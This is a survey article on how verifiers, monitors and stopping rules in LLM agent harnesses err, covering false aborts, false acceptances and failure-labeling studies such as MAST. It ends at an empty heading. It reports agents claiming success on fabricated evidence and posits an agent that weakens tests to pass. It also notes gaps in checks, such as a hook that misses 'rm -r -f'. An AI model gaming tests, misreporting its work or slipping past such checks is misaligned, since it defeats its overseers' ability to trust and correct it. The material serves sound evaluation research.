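# Verifier and Stopping-Rule Errors in LLM Agent Systems

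## What do verifiers and stopping rules do, and when is one in error?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands, reading the output and choosing what to do next. Often no person watches these steps, and automated checks take that person's place. A verifier is a check that accepts, rejects or scores a step or a result. A stopping rule is the condition under which the work ends, for example when it has gone on too long or looks likely to fail. Both can be in error, either by cutting off work that was on track to succeed or by letting bad work through. The agent also makes mistakes, so it takes some care to tell whether a failure came from the agent or from the checks around it.

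A language model by itself produces text and nothing else. The program around it, called the harness, builds each request to the model, runs the commands that the reply calls for, feeds the output back and goes round again until something ends the loop. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reduce this to a sum: an agent is a model plus a harness. They place the stop conditions in the harness's loop. The model can announce that it has finished, but code that somebody wrote beforehand settles whether the work ends there. That code can be very short. Mini-SWE-agent, the smallest system in the study, fits its whole harness into roughly 100 lines, including two limits, one on cost and one on steps. (Benchmark builders also speak of an "evaluation harness", which is a different thing: it runs the whole agent against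 a set of tasks and grades the results.)

### One run from start to finish

A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of an agent's actions and the results it observes. *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide to its kit for building agents on Claude models, describes a short run. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. In the first turn, the agent runs the test suite and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. It then replies in plain text that it has fixed the bug, and the loop ends because that reply calls no tools.

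A limit of two turns would have ended the same run one turn short of the edit, after the agent had reproduced the failures and opened the right files.

Without the limit, the run ended because the agent declared it finished. The kit labels such a result `success`, but the label only describes how the loop ended. The repair was checked only by the tests the agent chose to run. If the agent had weakened the tests and left the bug in place, the loop would have ended the same way, with the same label.

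### Where a check can act

The earliest check comes before an action takes effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach "hooks", small programs that run at fixed points in the loop. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example that inspects shell commands. When the agent asks to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder of build files, the hook's script finds the string `rm -rf` and returns a denial. The harness then blocks the command and passes the reason to the agent, which can try something else. Because the script only matches text, it blocks the deletion of a disposable folder as well as the deletion of a project, and it misses the same command written as `rm -r -f`. A script can also crash, and according to Anthropic's hooks guide, an unexpected exit code lets the action go ahead on most events unless the user has configured failures to block.

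During a run, a check can use the record so far to warn the agent or end the run, but it cannot undo a command that has already executed.

A check can also run when the agent declares itself finished. A `Stop` hook can send the agent back to work, and it may run a script, ask a model a single question, or start a second agent that runs the test suite itself. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a ready-made version. The user types a condition, such as that all tests in a folder pass, and after each turn a small, fast model classifies the condition as met, not yet met, or impossible. This model reads the conversation but runs no commands, so its only evidence about the tests is the agent's own output.

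A wrong "met" verdict ends the run with the work undone, and a wrong "impossible" abandons a task that the agent could have completed. A wrong "not yet met" keeps the agent working on a finished task. Claude Code has a further stopping rule for that case, which overrides a `Stop` hook that has blocked eight times in a row with no tool call in between.

The final check is on the result. In ordinary use, the checker may be a test suite, a reviewing model or a person. In a benchmark, it is the grader, which runs after the agent finishes. SWE-bench Verified, which gives agents real issues from Python projects, requires that the failing tests now pass and that the tests which passed before still pass. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation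 exists in the database. Most research on checkers' errors uses the grader's verdict as the reference for success, although graders also make errors.

### The usual kinds of check

Limits are the simplest stopping rules. Anthropic's kit documents two: `max_turns`, which caps rounds of tool use, and `max_budget_usd`, which caps spending. Neither applies unless the developer sets it, though the guide recommends a budget for agents in production, and its sample program allows 30 turns. When a run hits a limit, the kit returns an error label (`error_max_turns` or `error_max_budget_usd`) and no final text, but the developer can resume the session with a higher limit. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a loop that raises an exception when it exceeds the permitted turns. Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent* lists caps on turns, total tokens and output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that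 models read and write). The loop checks these caps only at the start of each round, so tools already requested run to completion. Time limits stop a run after a set period.

A loop detector checks whether an agent is repeating itself. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) computes a fingerprint of each tool call from the tool's name and arguments and compares it with those of the 20 most recent calls, which catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts only consecutive identical calls. It inserts a reminder at five and ends the run at eight identical failing calls. When a failure repeats, the harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) points out the repetition and tells the model to try a different action, without ending the run.

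These details determine which good runs a rule flags by mistake. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports three false alarms from a rule that allowed at most three identical requests in a run. In one of them, the agent kept rereading a list of mail labels while it created labels and tagged messages. It was making progress, and the list was presumably changing as it worked. A detector that counts only consecutive identical requests would not have flagged this run, because the agent made other calls in between.

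A monitor is a verifier that watches an unfinished run, predicts failure and can stop the run. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, built one from small language models trained on completed coding runs. It first checks a run at the fifth tool step, then every three steps. Each check uses the three most recent actions and their results to produce a failure score between 0 and 1. A single score at or above a threshold ends the run, so a longer run gives the monitor more chances to stop it wrongly. The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) ignores the noisy opening steps, then waits for several votes against the run, either in total or in a row, before stopping it. An agent can also monitor itself. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, replayed unfinished runs to the model that had produced them and asked it at every turn to estimate the remaining cost or declare the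 task impossible.

Test suites and model judges are the common verifiers for finished work. Tests are cheap and give the same answer each time, but they can reject a correct solution in a form their author did not foresee. A model judge handles open-ended work better but may give different answers to the same question. Anthropic advises calibrating model judges against human graders.

The harness has to record which rule ended a run. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists eight ways for an agent's turn to end, including a normal finish, a press of the Stop button, a step limit, a spending cap and a final failure, and requires every turn to have exactly one recorded reason for ending. Without that record, finished work looks the same as work that failed partway. When the connection to the model closed with no stated reason, Joshi's own harness stored the cut-off reply as a complete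 one. This is a harness fault, a failure caused by the surrounding program or a service provider rather than by any decision of the agent.

### Four errors

| Error | What the check does | What is true | In the `auth.ts` run |
|---|---|---|---|
| False abort | Stops the run | The run would have succeeded | A two-turn limit ends the run before the edit |
| False continue | Lets the run go on | The run ends in failure | The agent edits the wrong file for forty turns and no monitor reacts |
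| False acceptance | Approves a step or result | The step or result is wrong | A judge approves a "repair" that only weakened the tests |
| False rejection | Refuses a step or result | The step or result is right | A test that expects one exact error message fails a sound repair |

Liang and colleagues call a false abort a false kill, while Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, call it a false alarm. Judging an abort to be false requires a claim about what the run would have done if it had continued, which nobody observes once the run has stopped.

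An agent can make a mistake during a run and still succeed. For example, it may misread a file, act on the misreading, see a test fail and correct itself. The misreading is an intermediate error, and a run with such an error is recoverable if continuing it would still lead to success. A verifier is correct to reject the mistaken step, but stopping a recoverable run because of that step is a false abort by the monitor.

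A run can be on track at the fifth step and go wrong at the thirtieth, which complicates the labeling of false continues. Liang and colleagues label every stretch of a failed run as one to abort, including any early stretch in which nothing had yet gone wrong. Some of the false continues counted this way are therefore failures to predict a mistake that had not yet happened, and no check could have detected it at that point.

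Researchers also disagree about how to count runs that exceed their budget. Lin and colleagues count a run as feasible only if it succeeds within its budget, and they treat a run that exceeds the cap as a failure. Liang and colleagues count a run that eventually passes as a success even if it uses a lot of resources, and they treat cutting it off as a loss. The second reading fits the definition of a false abort better, because it separates whether the run would have succeeded from whether success was worth the resources. A developer with a fixed budget may knowingly accept false aborts, but they still belong in the count.

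### Two hundred runs

Suppose an agent makes 200 runs. If left alone, 100 would succeed and 100 would fail. A monitor watches every run, and a final check examines those that reach the end.

| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor stops the run | 10 (false aborts) | 40 |
| Final check rejects the result | 9 (false rejections) | 48 |
| Final check accepts the result | 81 | 12 (false acceptances) |
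| Total | 100 | 100 |

The monitor lets 60 failing runs continue (false continues), and the final check catches 48 of them. The system accepts the other 12, so about 13% of its 93 accepted runs are wrong. Of the 107 runs it does not accept, 19 (about 18%) are good runs that the monitor or final check wrongly stopped or rejected. Counting all 107 as agent failures therefore overstates how often the agent fails.

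The system accepted 93 of 200 runs, or 46.5%, which is close to the agent's true success rate of 50%. But it gave the wrong final verdict on 31 runs. The acceptance rate shows little of this error because the wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel.

Without the monitor, the final check would accept 90 good runs and 20 bad ones, assuming it erred at the same rates. With the monitor, it accepts 81 good runs and 12 bad ones. The monitor therefore lost nine good results, kept out eight bad ones, and saved the computing that the stopped runs would still have used. The assumption of equal rates is generous, since the final check may well err on the same runs as the monitor.

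The share of accepted runs that are wrong depends on how often the agent succeeds. If only 20 of the 200 runs would succeed and the two checkers' error rates stay the same, the system accepts about 38 runs, and more than half of them (about 22) are wrong.

### What counts as "positive"

Papers report these errors using terms such as false positives, precision and recall, but they differ on what counts as a positive. For a monitor, a positive is usually a failure. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* defines its false-positive rate as the share of successful runs that the monitor wrongly aborts, and its recall as the share of failing runs that it catches. Lin and colleagues likewise take "impossible" as the positive class. For a check on results, a positive is normally a pass, so a false positive is a bad result that the check accepted. "False positive" can therefore refer to opposite errors, such as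 the 10 good runs that the monitor stopped and the 12 bad results that the final check accepted.

Monitor papers also do not all define recall the same way. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) defines it as the share of successful runs that survive the monitor. The monitor in the example has a recall of 90% by that definition and 40% by the one in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. The meaning of a high score varies too. A high score from the StopLoss monitor means that failure is likely, while the verifiers that Sadhuka and colleagues study usually give high scores to runs that look correct.

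## How often do studies of failed agent runs report these errors?

Most counts of these errors come from studies in which people or models read the logs of finished runs and label what went wrong. Faulty checking is common in nearly all of these studies, but the reported figures range from 9% to 94%, and much of that variation comes from differences in how the studies count. They reveal very little about false aborts, because the log of a stopped run can't show whether the run would have succeeded if it had continued.

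### MAST and its fourteen failure modes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a set of labels that several later studies use. A multi-agent system divides a task among several language-model agents with different roles, such as a programmer and a reviewer.

Six experts began by reading 150 runs of five such systems without a preset list of categories, each spending more than 20 hours. They noted the failures they saw, compared their notes across systems and continued until further runs revealed no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then independently labeled five runs at a time, resolved their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. After three rounds they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. This figure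 comes from a few runs and from people who had already settled their earlier disagreements, so new annotators working only from the written definitions might well agree less. A further round on two systems that had not been used to develop the labels gave a kappa of 0.79.

OpenAI's o1 model labeled all 1,642 runs of seven systems in the final collection, while people labeled only a small part of them. Agreement between o1 and the human experts reached a kappa of 0.77 when the model's instructions included examples of human labels, and 0.58 when they did not. Even with the examples, o1 missed about a quarter of the labels the experts had assigned.

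Four of the 14 modes concern stopping and checking:

| Mode | What the label means | Share | Nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | The agents do not recognize when to end and go on needlessly | 12.4% | A stopping rule that is missing or fails to act |
| Premature termination | The work ends before its objectives are met | 6.2% | A false abort, if the run would have succeeded |
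| No or incomplete verification | The system skips all or part of a proper check | 8.2% | False acceptance |
| Incorrect verification | A check takes place but does not validate the result adequately | 9.1% | False acceptance |

One logged example of the top row comes from AG2, a framework for building agents that converse. The assistant correctly replied that a word problem about gift bows couldn't be solved with the data given, but the other agent kept telling it to continue. A rule that ended the conversation on "unsolvable" would have prevented this, so the fix could be in the harness even though the label describes the agents' behavior.

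MAST has no failure mode for false rejection. If a reviewing agent rejects correct work, an annotator has to label the episode as something else, perhaps step repetition, or leave it out.

### What the percentages measure

The 9.1% that Cemri and colleagues report for incorrect verification must be a share of all the labels assigned, not a share of runs. They describe their percentages as the prevalence of each mode in 1,642 runs, but the 14 percentages add up to 100 even though a single run can carry several labels.

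An error's share of runs can be much larger than its share of labels. The paper's appendix counts labels for 400 runs with open models, 100 for each pairing of model and system. In ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, the small model CodeLlama produced an incorrect verification in 69 of 100 runs. The annotator gave those 100 runs 801 labels in total, about eight each, so the 69 cases make up only 9% of the labels. Readers can't convert the headline percentages into shares of runs without knowing how many labels each run received.

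MAST's shares have also changed between versions of the paper, so anyone who cites one should name the version. *Maat* (2026), which matches its own checks to MAST modes, leaves out the frequencies of individual modes because of these changes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents a breakdown of its own runs on computer outages, but its shares for the three groups of modes (44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%) and for the individual modes match MAST's. These figures appear to have been copied from MAST and should not count as a replication.

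### How much depends on the system

The errors differ sharply between systems. Premature termination was frequent in AppWorld, where a supervising agent directs specialists for email, music and other apps. Cemri and colleagues suggest that the agents could not easily tell when the work was done because they had no predefined workflow. In HyperAgent, a system for fixing software bugs, the errors were mostly repeated steps and incorrect verification. These results do not show which system is better, because they come from 30 runs per system and the systems worked on different tasks.

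A fairer comparison is between ChatDev and MetaGPT, another simulated software company, on the same 100 programming tasks with the same model, GPT-4o. MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures of system design and of coordination between agents, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Cemri and colleagues say the likely reason is that ChatDev has separate testing and review phases. The two systems differed even more in stopping errors when both used the open model Qwen2.5-Coder. The annotator found premature termination in 1 of 100 ChatDev runs and 47 of 100 MetaGPT runs, but unawareness of termination conditions in 94 ChatDev runs and 3 MetaGPT runs. Each comparison used the same model for both systems, so these differences come from the roles, workflow and end conditions built around it.

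A review phase does not by itself guarantee that a program works. ChatDev wrote a chess program that compiled and passed its reviews but had bugs when played, because no check compared it with the rules of chess. MetaGPT's attempt at a chess program shows how this can happen. Its logged tests check that a knight, bishop, rook, queen and king can each make one legal move. None of them checks that the program rejects an illegal move by one of these pieces, so a program that let them move anywhere would pass.

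Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair ChatDev. In the main text, they credit a new check of the task's high-level objective with raising success by 15.6 percentage points. According to the appendix, the rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6% on 32 programming tasks (from 8 successful programs to 13), but they had also made ChatDev repeat its work until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that all the reviews were satisfied, up to a maximum number of rounds. The gain therefore came from the combination of a stricter verifier, a new stopping rule and more rounds of repair. Better role instructions alone raised the rate to 34.4%. In AG2, a similar redesign that let only a verifier agent end the conversation improved success on math problems by about 4.6 points with GPT-4o and by less than one point, which was within the noise, with GPT-4.

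MAST's collection covers GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open coding models, all several generations behind the models in current agents. Its definitions are still used, but its frequencies come from systems that few people would now choose to run.

### The same labels on newer models

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, a team that includes three of MAST's developers, applied the labels to 310 runs of a single agent on ITBench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in computer clusters. Failed runs carried 2.6 modes on average with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. The team calls incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* gives rates for the same three models:

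| Model | Incorrect verification in failed runs | In successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of this link follows from how runs are labeled. An agent that submits a wrong diagnosis has accepted it, so an annotator who knows the diagnosis is wrong can nearly always find a check that was missing or too weak. The successful runs are more informative. Half of those with GPT-OSS-120B contained an incorrect verification. Sebin and colleagues list incorrect verification as fatal in one place and recoverable in another. They are more consistent about the two termination modes, which they count among the errors that agents rarely recover from.

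Step repetition, the most frequent failure mode in MAST, was a poor sign of failure. It appeared in more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. Agents often query a metric again to check whether a repair worked, so a loop detector tuned to MAST's label would stop many successful runs.

### One cause for each failed run

Other studies give each failed run a single cause, so the percentages add up to 100%. *CLI-Universe* (2026) does this for Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks graded by automated tests. Each model attempted every task twice. GPT-5.4 then read each failed run and picked the main cause from nine failure modes adapted from MAST.

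For the four strongest models in the study, verification errors were the largest class, at 47–60% of failures. The models differed in how their checking failed. Claude Opus 4.6 usually ran some check, but 36% of its failures were "weak verification", meaning the check was too shallow to expose the fault, against 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex. "No/incorrect verification" accounted for 47% of the GPT model's failures and 20% of Opus's. *CLI-Universe* interprets the GPT model's figure as a habit of skipping the check, but the category also includes checks the agent performed wrongly, so the percentages alone do not establish that habit. The counts are also small. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, which makes 178 runs per model. If a model failed 70 of those, 36% would be about 25 runs.

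In a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model trained by the same team, verification errors made up a smaller share of failures (27%) and step repetition made up a larger share (23%, compared with 0–7% for the stronger models). The smaller model more often got stuck before it had a result to check. A rising share of verification failures can therefore mean that agents have become better at avoiding other failures.

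Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, reported very different results on a related benchmark, the original Terminal-Bench. They examined 1,794 runs on 89 of its tasks, produced by seven models in three harnesses; 1,184 of the runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read each failed run in full and decided every final label. Their agreement on the cause of failure was 0.83 (kappa).

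The team marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, which determined the failure; lock-in, the step after which the agent never got back on course; and the earliest visible sign of trouble. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16. In one failed run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without any message. The agent treated the lack of a message as success and built the entire site in the wrong folder. An error message appeared only at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository.

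Lock-in is judged in hindsight from the agent's failure to recover, which does not prove that recovery was impossible. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, but 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by cause. The agent acted on an unverified assumption in 30.7% of failed runs, lacked some necessary knowledge in 24.0%, and neglected a stated requirement in 14.9%. None of the categories is specific to verification at the end of a run. The closest are acting before a basic check (3.7%) and continuing despite contrary evidence (4.1%). Together they account for less than 8%, compared with roughly half in *CLI-Universe*.

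The two studies used different models, but they differ more in the question they asked. Zhao and colleagues looked for the error that started the run toward failure. For GPT-5's website, that error is at step 2. An annotator asking why the agent submitted bad work could just as reasonably choose the agent's failure to check its location. Both labels are accurate, but a table that gives each run a single cause can include only one of them.

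Only 18% of the failed runs stopped soon after lock-in, which bears directly on false continues. In 24%, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 steps, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after lock-in. In another 28%, it mostly ran checks that could no longer change the outcome. In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some point claimed success on fabricated evidence, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after lock-in. A stopping rule that relies on the agent's own declaration is therefore least reliable in failing runs, where a correct decision matters most.

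In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered, typically within five steps. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but the agent responded to at least one signal in time in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could catch failures as they happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening stretches of 600 runs, without knowing how they ended, and judged whether each had already passed lock-in. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in cases. Adding the task's core requirements to its instructions increased the share it caught to 28.8%. It raised false alarms on 2–3% of the early stretches of successful runs. Few of its alarms came before lock-in, so it gave little early warning.

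### Why the figures cannot be added or ranked

Four more counts widen the range. *APEX-SWE* (2026) covers software tasks that require reading logs. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) has agents work with calendars, notes and email. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examines 800 runs on research projects. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audits 100 failures on tasks where the agent must find some of the requirements in a project's records.

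| Study | Faulty checking, as reported | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 17.3% no, incomplete or incorrect verification | All labels |
| *APEX-SWE* | 28% insufficient verification | "Failure signals" |
| *STAGE-Claw* | 59.2% verification failures | Failed runs, several labels each |
| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | 69.0% circular validation | All runs, several labels each |
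| *CLI-Universe* | 47–60% verification class, including premature termination | Failed runs, one label each |
| *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* | 21% where the agent's own check showed the fault and no edit followed | Failed runs, one label each |

Whether checking looks like a bigger problem in *STAGE-Claw* or in MAST depends on the denominator. The seven kinds of failure that *STAGE-Claw* lists add up to 445% of failed runs, or more than four labels per run. As a share of those labels, its 59.2% of failed runs becomes about 13%, which is below MAST's 17.3%.

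Single labels avoid this difficulty but record only one of the contributing errors. They also depend on how far back the annotator looks for a cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the fault to a step earlier than the one in the original human label in 37 of 88 failed runs. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) assigns each failed run both a set of failure modes and one primary mode, which preserves more information than a single label.

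Even categories with similar names cover different errors. MAST groups missing checks with incomplete ones, while *CLI-Universe* groups them with incorrect ones. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST to single agents and puts premature termination and unawareness of termination conditions under one code, so agents that quit too early and agents that cannot stop are counted together. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which drew on published research and problems reported on GitHub, judged that MAST could not express 39 of 50 sampled failures.

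Reported rates also depend on who or what labels the runs, because human readers and models both have to decide how to count doubtful cases. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* finds premature termination established in 16.1% of runs, but including the cases it raises with reservations would bring that to about 30%. Fixed rules remove this discretion, so the same record always receives the same label. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) used such rules to label about 38,500 imperfect attempts to find security flaws. The rules distinguish early stops from wrong submissions, but they cannot show whether a fruitless search came from misunderstanding the flaw or from looking in the wrong folder.

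The shares also vary with the harness, even for the same model. Zhao and colleagues class an error as epistemic when the agent had the information to avoid it but misused that information. Such errors caused 57% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures in one harness and 80% in another.

Finally, studies differ in which runs they leave out. Zhao and colleagues were studying the agents' behavior, so they excluded timeouts and the 1,197 of 5,040 possible runs that ended abnormally or never finished. Their data therefore omit any run that a time limit cut off when it was about to succeed. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, kept the runs that hit its limit, which made up 41.7% of its failures. Its count does not show how many would have succeeded with a larger budget.

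## How is a checker's error told apart from an ordinary task failure?

A checker is wrong to stop a run only if the run would have succeeded had it continued, and wrong to approve a step or result only if that step or result was already incorrect at the time. A failed run does not by itself show that the checker was wrong, because agents fail at many tasks that no checker could have helped them complete.

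A person can judge an approval by inspecting the work the checker approved. Suppose a checker approves an agent's work at step 5, the agent deletes a necessary file at step 30, and the run fails. If the work was sound at step 5, the approval was correct. A decision to stop a run is harder to judge because its correctness depends on what would have happened if the run had continued.

### Applying a monitor to finished runs

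The usual solution is to let every run finish and apply the monitor afterwards. Liang and colleagues tested StopLoss by letting coding agents finish without a monitor, grading the results, and then working out where the monitor would have stopped each recorded run. A stop counted as a false abort if the recorded run went on to pass its tests. They excluded runs without a valid verdict.

Over many runs, this gives a sound estimate of how often a monitor stops good ones, but it is weaker evidence about any single run. Language model output is partly random, so the same agent can continue from the same point in many ways, and the recording contains only one of them. A run may therefore have passed by luck, or failed despite having a good chance of success when the monitor would have stopped it.

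The method also works only for monitors that do nothing except stop runs. A warning changes what the agent does next, so the old recording no longer shows what would have followed. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran agents on the same tasks with and without a critic. The critic is a model that predicts failure and then either warns the agent or undoes its last action. The study counted recoveries (tasks that failed without the critic and succeeded with it) and disruptions (the reverse). Let *p* be the failure rate without the critic, *r* the share of those failures that recover, and *d* the share of successes that the critic disrupts. The critic changes the success rate by *p·r − (1 − p)·d*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d/(r + d)*.

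In a 50-task pilot on simulated household chores, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%. The critic could therefore help only an agent that failed more than about 82% of the time. This agent failed about 89% of the time, and the critic did help a little. The estimate of *d* is rough because, at that failure rate, the critic had only about five successes to disrupt. Some of the disruptions may also be due to chance, since two unaided runs on the same task can end differently.

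### Which continuation?

Whether a run "would have succeeded" depends on how it would have continued. The same agent might have carried on from that point, another attempt might have started from scratch, or a person or another program might have helped.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 47 failed runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. For selected steps in each run, they rebuilt the state of the computer by executing the recorded commands again, then let the same agent continue with its remaining budget of steps. They did this at least eight times per selected step, and 32 times where precision mattered most. The share of continuations that pass the tests estimates the "prefix value", the probability that this agent succeeds from that point. The measurement takes a lot of computation, with an average of 331 continuations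 per failed run.

One run concerned a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. Nine of 32 continuations from the state just before step 6 succeeded. At step 6 the agent ran a file search that led it to the wrong part of the code, and from then on 0 of 32 succeeded. A monitor that stopped this run after step 5 would have lost a 28% chance of success, while stopping it one step later would have lost almost nothing. Because the original run failed, a test on recorded runs would count both stops as correct.

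For a single run, a false abort is a matter of degree. Shen and colleagues place the point of no return at the first step where they can be 95% confident that the chance of success stays below 15% from that step on. All 47 runs reached such a point, typically six steps after the largest drop in the chance of success. In 30 of the runs, the chance declined over several steps, and no single drop made up half of the total loss. The step limit also affects these estimates, because 31% of the continuations ran out of steps and some of them might have passed with a higher limit.

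Restarting can be better than continuing, even when a run could still succeed. In 30 of the failed runs, Shen and colleagues found a step at which restarting looked at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed. They then made 240 fresh attempts, each limited to the steps the original run had left. Of these, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. Restarting used the budget better, but stopping the roughly one quarter of runs that would have succeeded is still a false abort.

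Counting several tries as one makes a run look easier to recover. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) resumes failed runs of agents that operate a computer's screen, makes up to five continuations from the same state, and reports how often at least one succeeds (Success@K). If each try independently has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five succeeds about 83% of the time. A monitor that stops such a run gives up a 30% chance of success, not 83%, unless the system would have made all five tries.

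*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a debugging system that finds a suspected mistake in a failed run, edits the plan or an instruction at that step, and runs the agents again from there. In tests on questions that require web research, 18–28% of the edited attempts succeeded. These successes show that the runs were repairable, but not that stopping them would have been a mistake, because the agents would not have made the edits themselves. The outcome also depended on the tools. In some runs, the web-browsing agent could not carry out a sensible instruction because it could not jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files. After the team fixed both problems, the system solved three more cases.

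### Hard tasks and bad runs

A monitor can predict failures well by recognizing hard tasks, without detecting anything wrong in a run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tasks from Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times, succeeding in nine runs of the first task and one run of the second. A predictor that never looks at the runs could give every run of the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the second a score of 0.9.

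The usual measure of such a predictor is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 20 runs contain 10 failures and 10 successes, which form 100 failure-success pairs. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly because the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one. Another 18 pairs tie because both runs come from the same task, and the predictor ranks the remaining pair wrongly. Its AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, although it cannot distinguish any two runs of the same task.

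Pairs from the same task become very rare as the number of tasks grows. They made up less than 0.07% of all pairs in the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analyzed, so an AUROC pooled across tasks mostly measures how well a predictor separates hard tasks from easy ones. On about 80,000 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task had an AUROC of 0.945 when pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks.

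Real monitors did little better within tasks early in a run, scoring about 0.50–0.55. In simulations with a limited token budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84–0.93. The evidence improves as a run goes on. For SWE-agent, one predictor's within-task score rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures were also easier to predict for weak models than for strong ones. A high pooled score is poor evidence that a monitor can pick out the runs to stop, though monitoring may still be useful, particularly late in a run. StopLoss cannot be scored within tasks on the published evaluation because each agent contributed only one run per task.

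A monitor that stopped every run of the harder Django task would make nine correct stops and only one false abort, but it could not tell the run that would have succeeded from the nine that would have failed. Its prediction is useful for deciding whether to attempt the task at all, or which model to use.

Task difficulty also limits how many false aborts are possible. Shen and colleagues' agent solved 77 of 150 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. When an agent fails a task it has never solved, the cause is most likely an ordinary task failure. Stopping such a run early probably loses nothing, although eight attempts cannot rule out a small chance of success.

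### The "decisive step" in Who&When

An agent's mistake and a checker's failure to catch it are separate errors, often many steps apart. The best-known benchmark that gives each failed run a single label is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, each labeled with the agent responsible and the "decisive" step. An error is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the label goes to the earliest.

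Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs and assigning these labels. They were unsure of 15–30% of their own labels and settled doubtful cases by discussion. They did not test the labels by correcting a step and running the system again.

In the formal definition, Zhang and colleagues also adjust the actions after the corrected step "to ensure correctness". If every later action is correct, almost any early mistake counts as decisive, even one from which the agent would have recovered unaided. A decisive step in this sense does not show when the run became unrecoverable, which is what matters for judging a decision to stop.

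Other researchers have found such labels hard to reproduce. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the runs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. Nine of those 14 runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistake, and in seven the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), experts disagreed about which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to write code. Agreement was better in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), where alpha, which is read like kappa, was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step in independent first-round labels.

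Even agreement would not prove the labels right. Shen and colleagues asked four AI models to mark the first mistake in coding runs, then measured the agent's chance of success before and after each marked step. The chance did not drop at 64 of 95 marked steps. The two newest models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator marked a mistake in only one of those ten, but the chance of success also did not drop at half of the human-marked steps that the team tested.

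### Ninety-five failed runs, traced from origin to end

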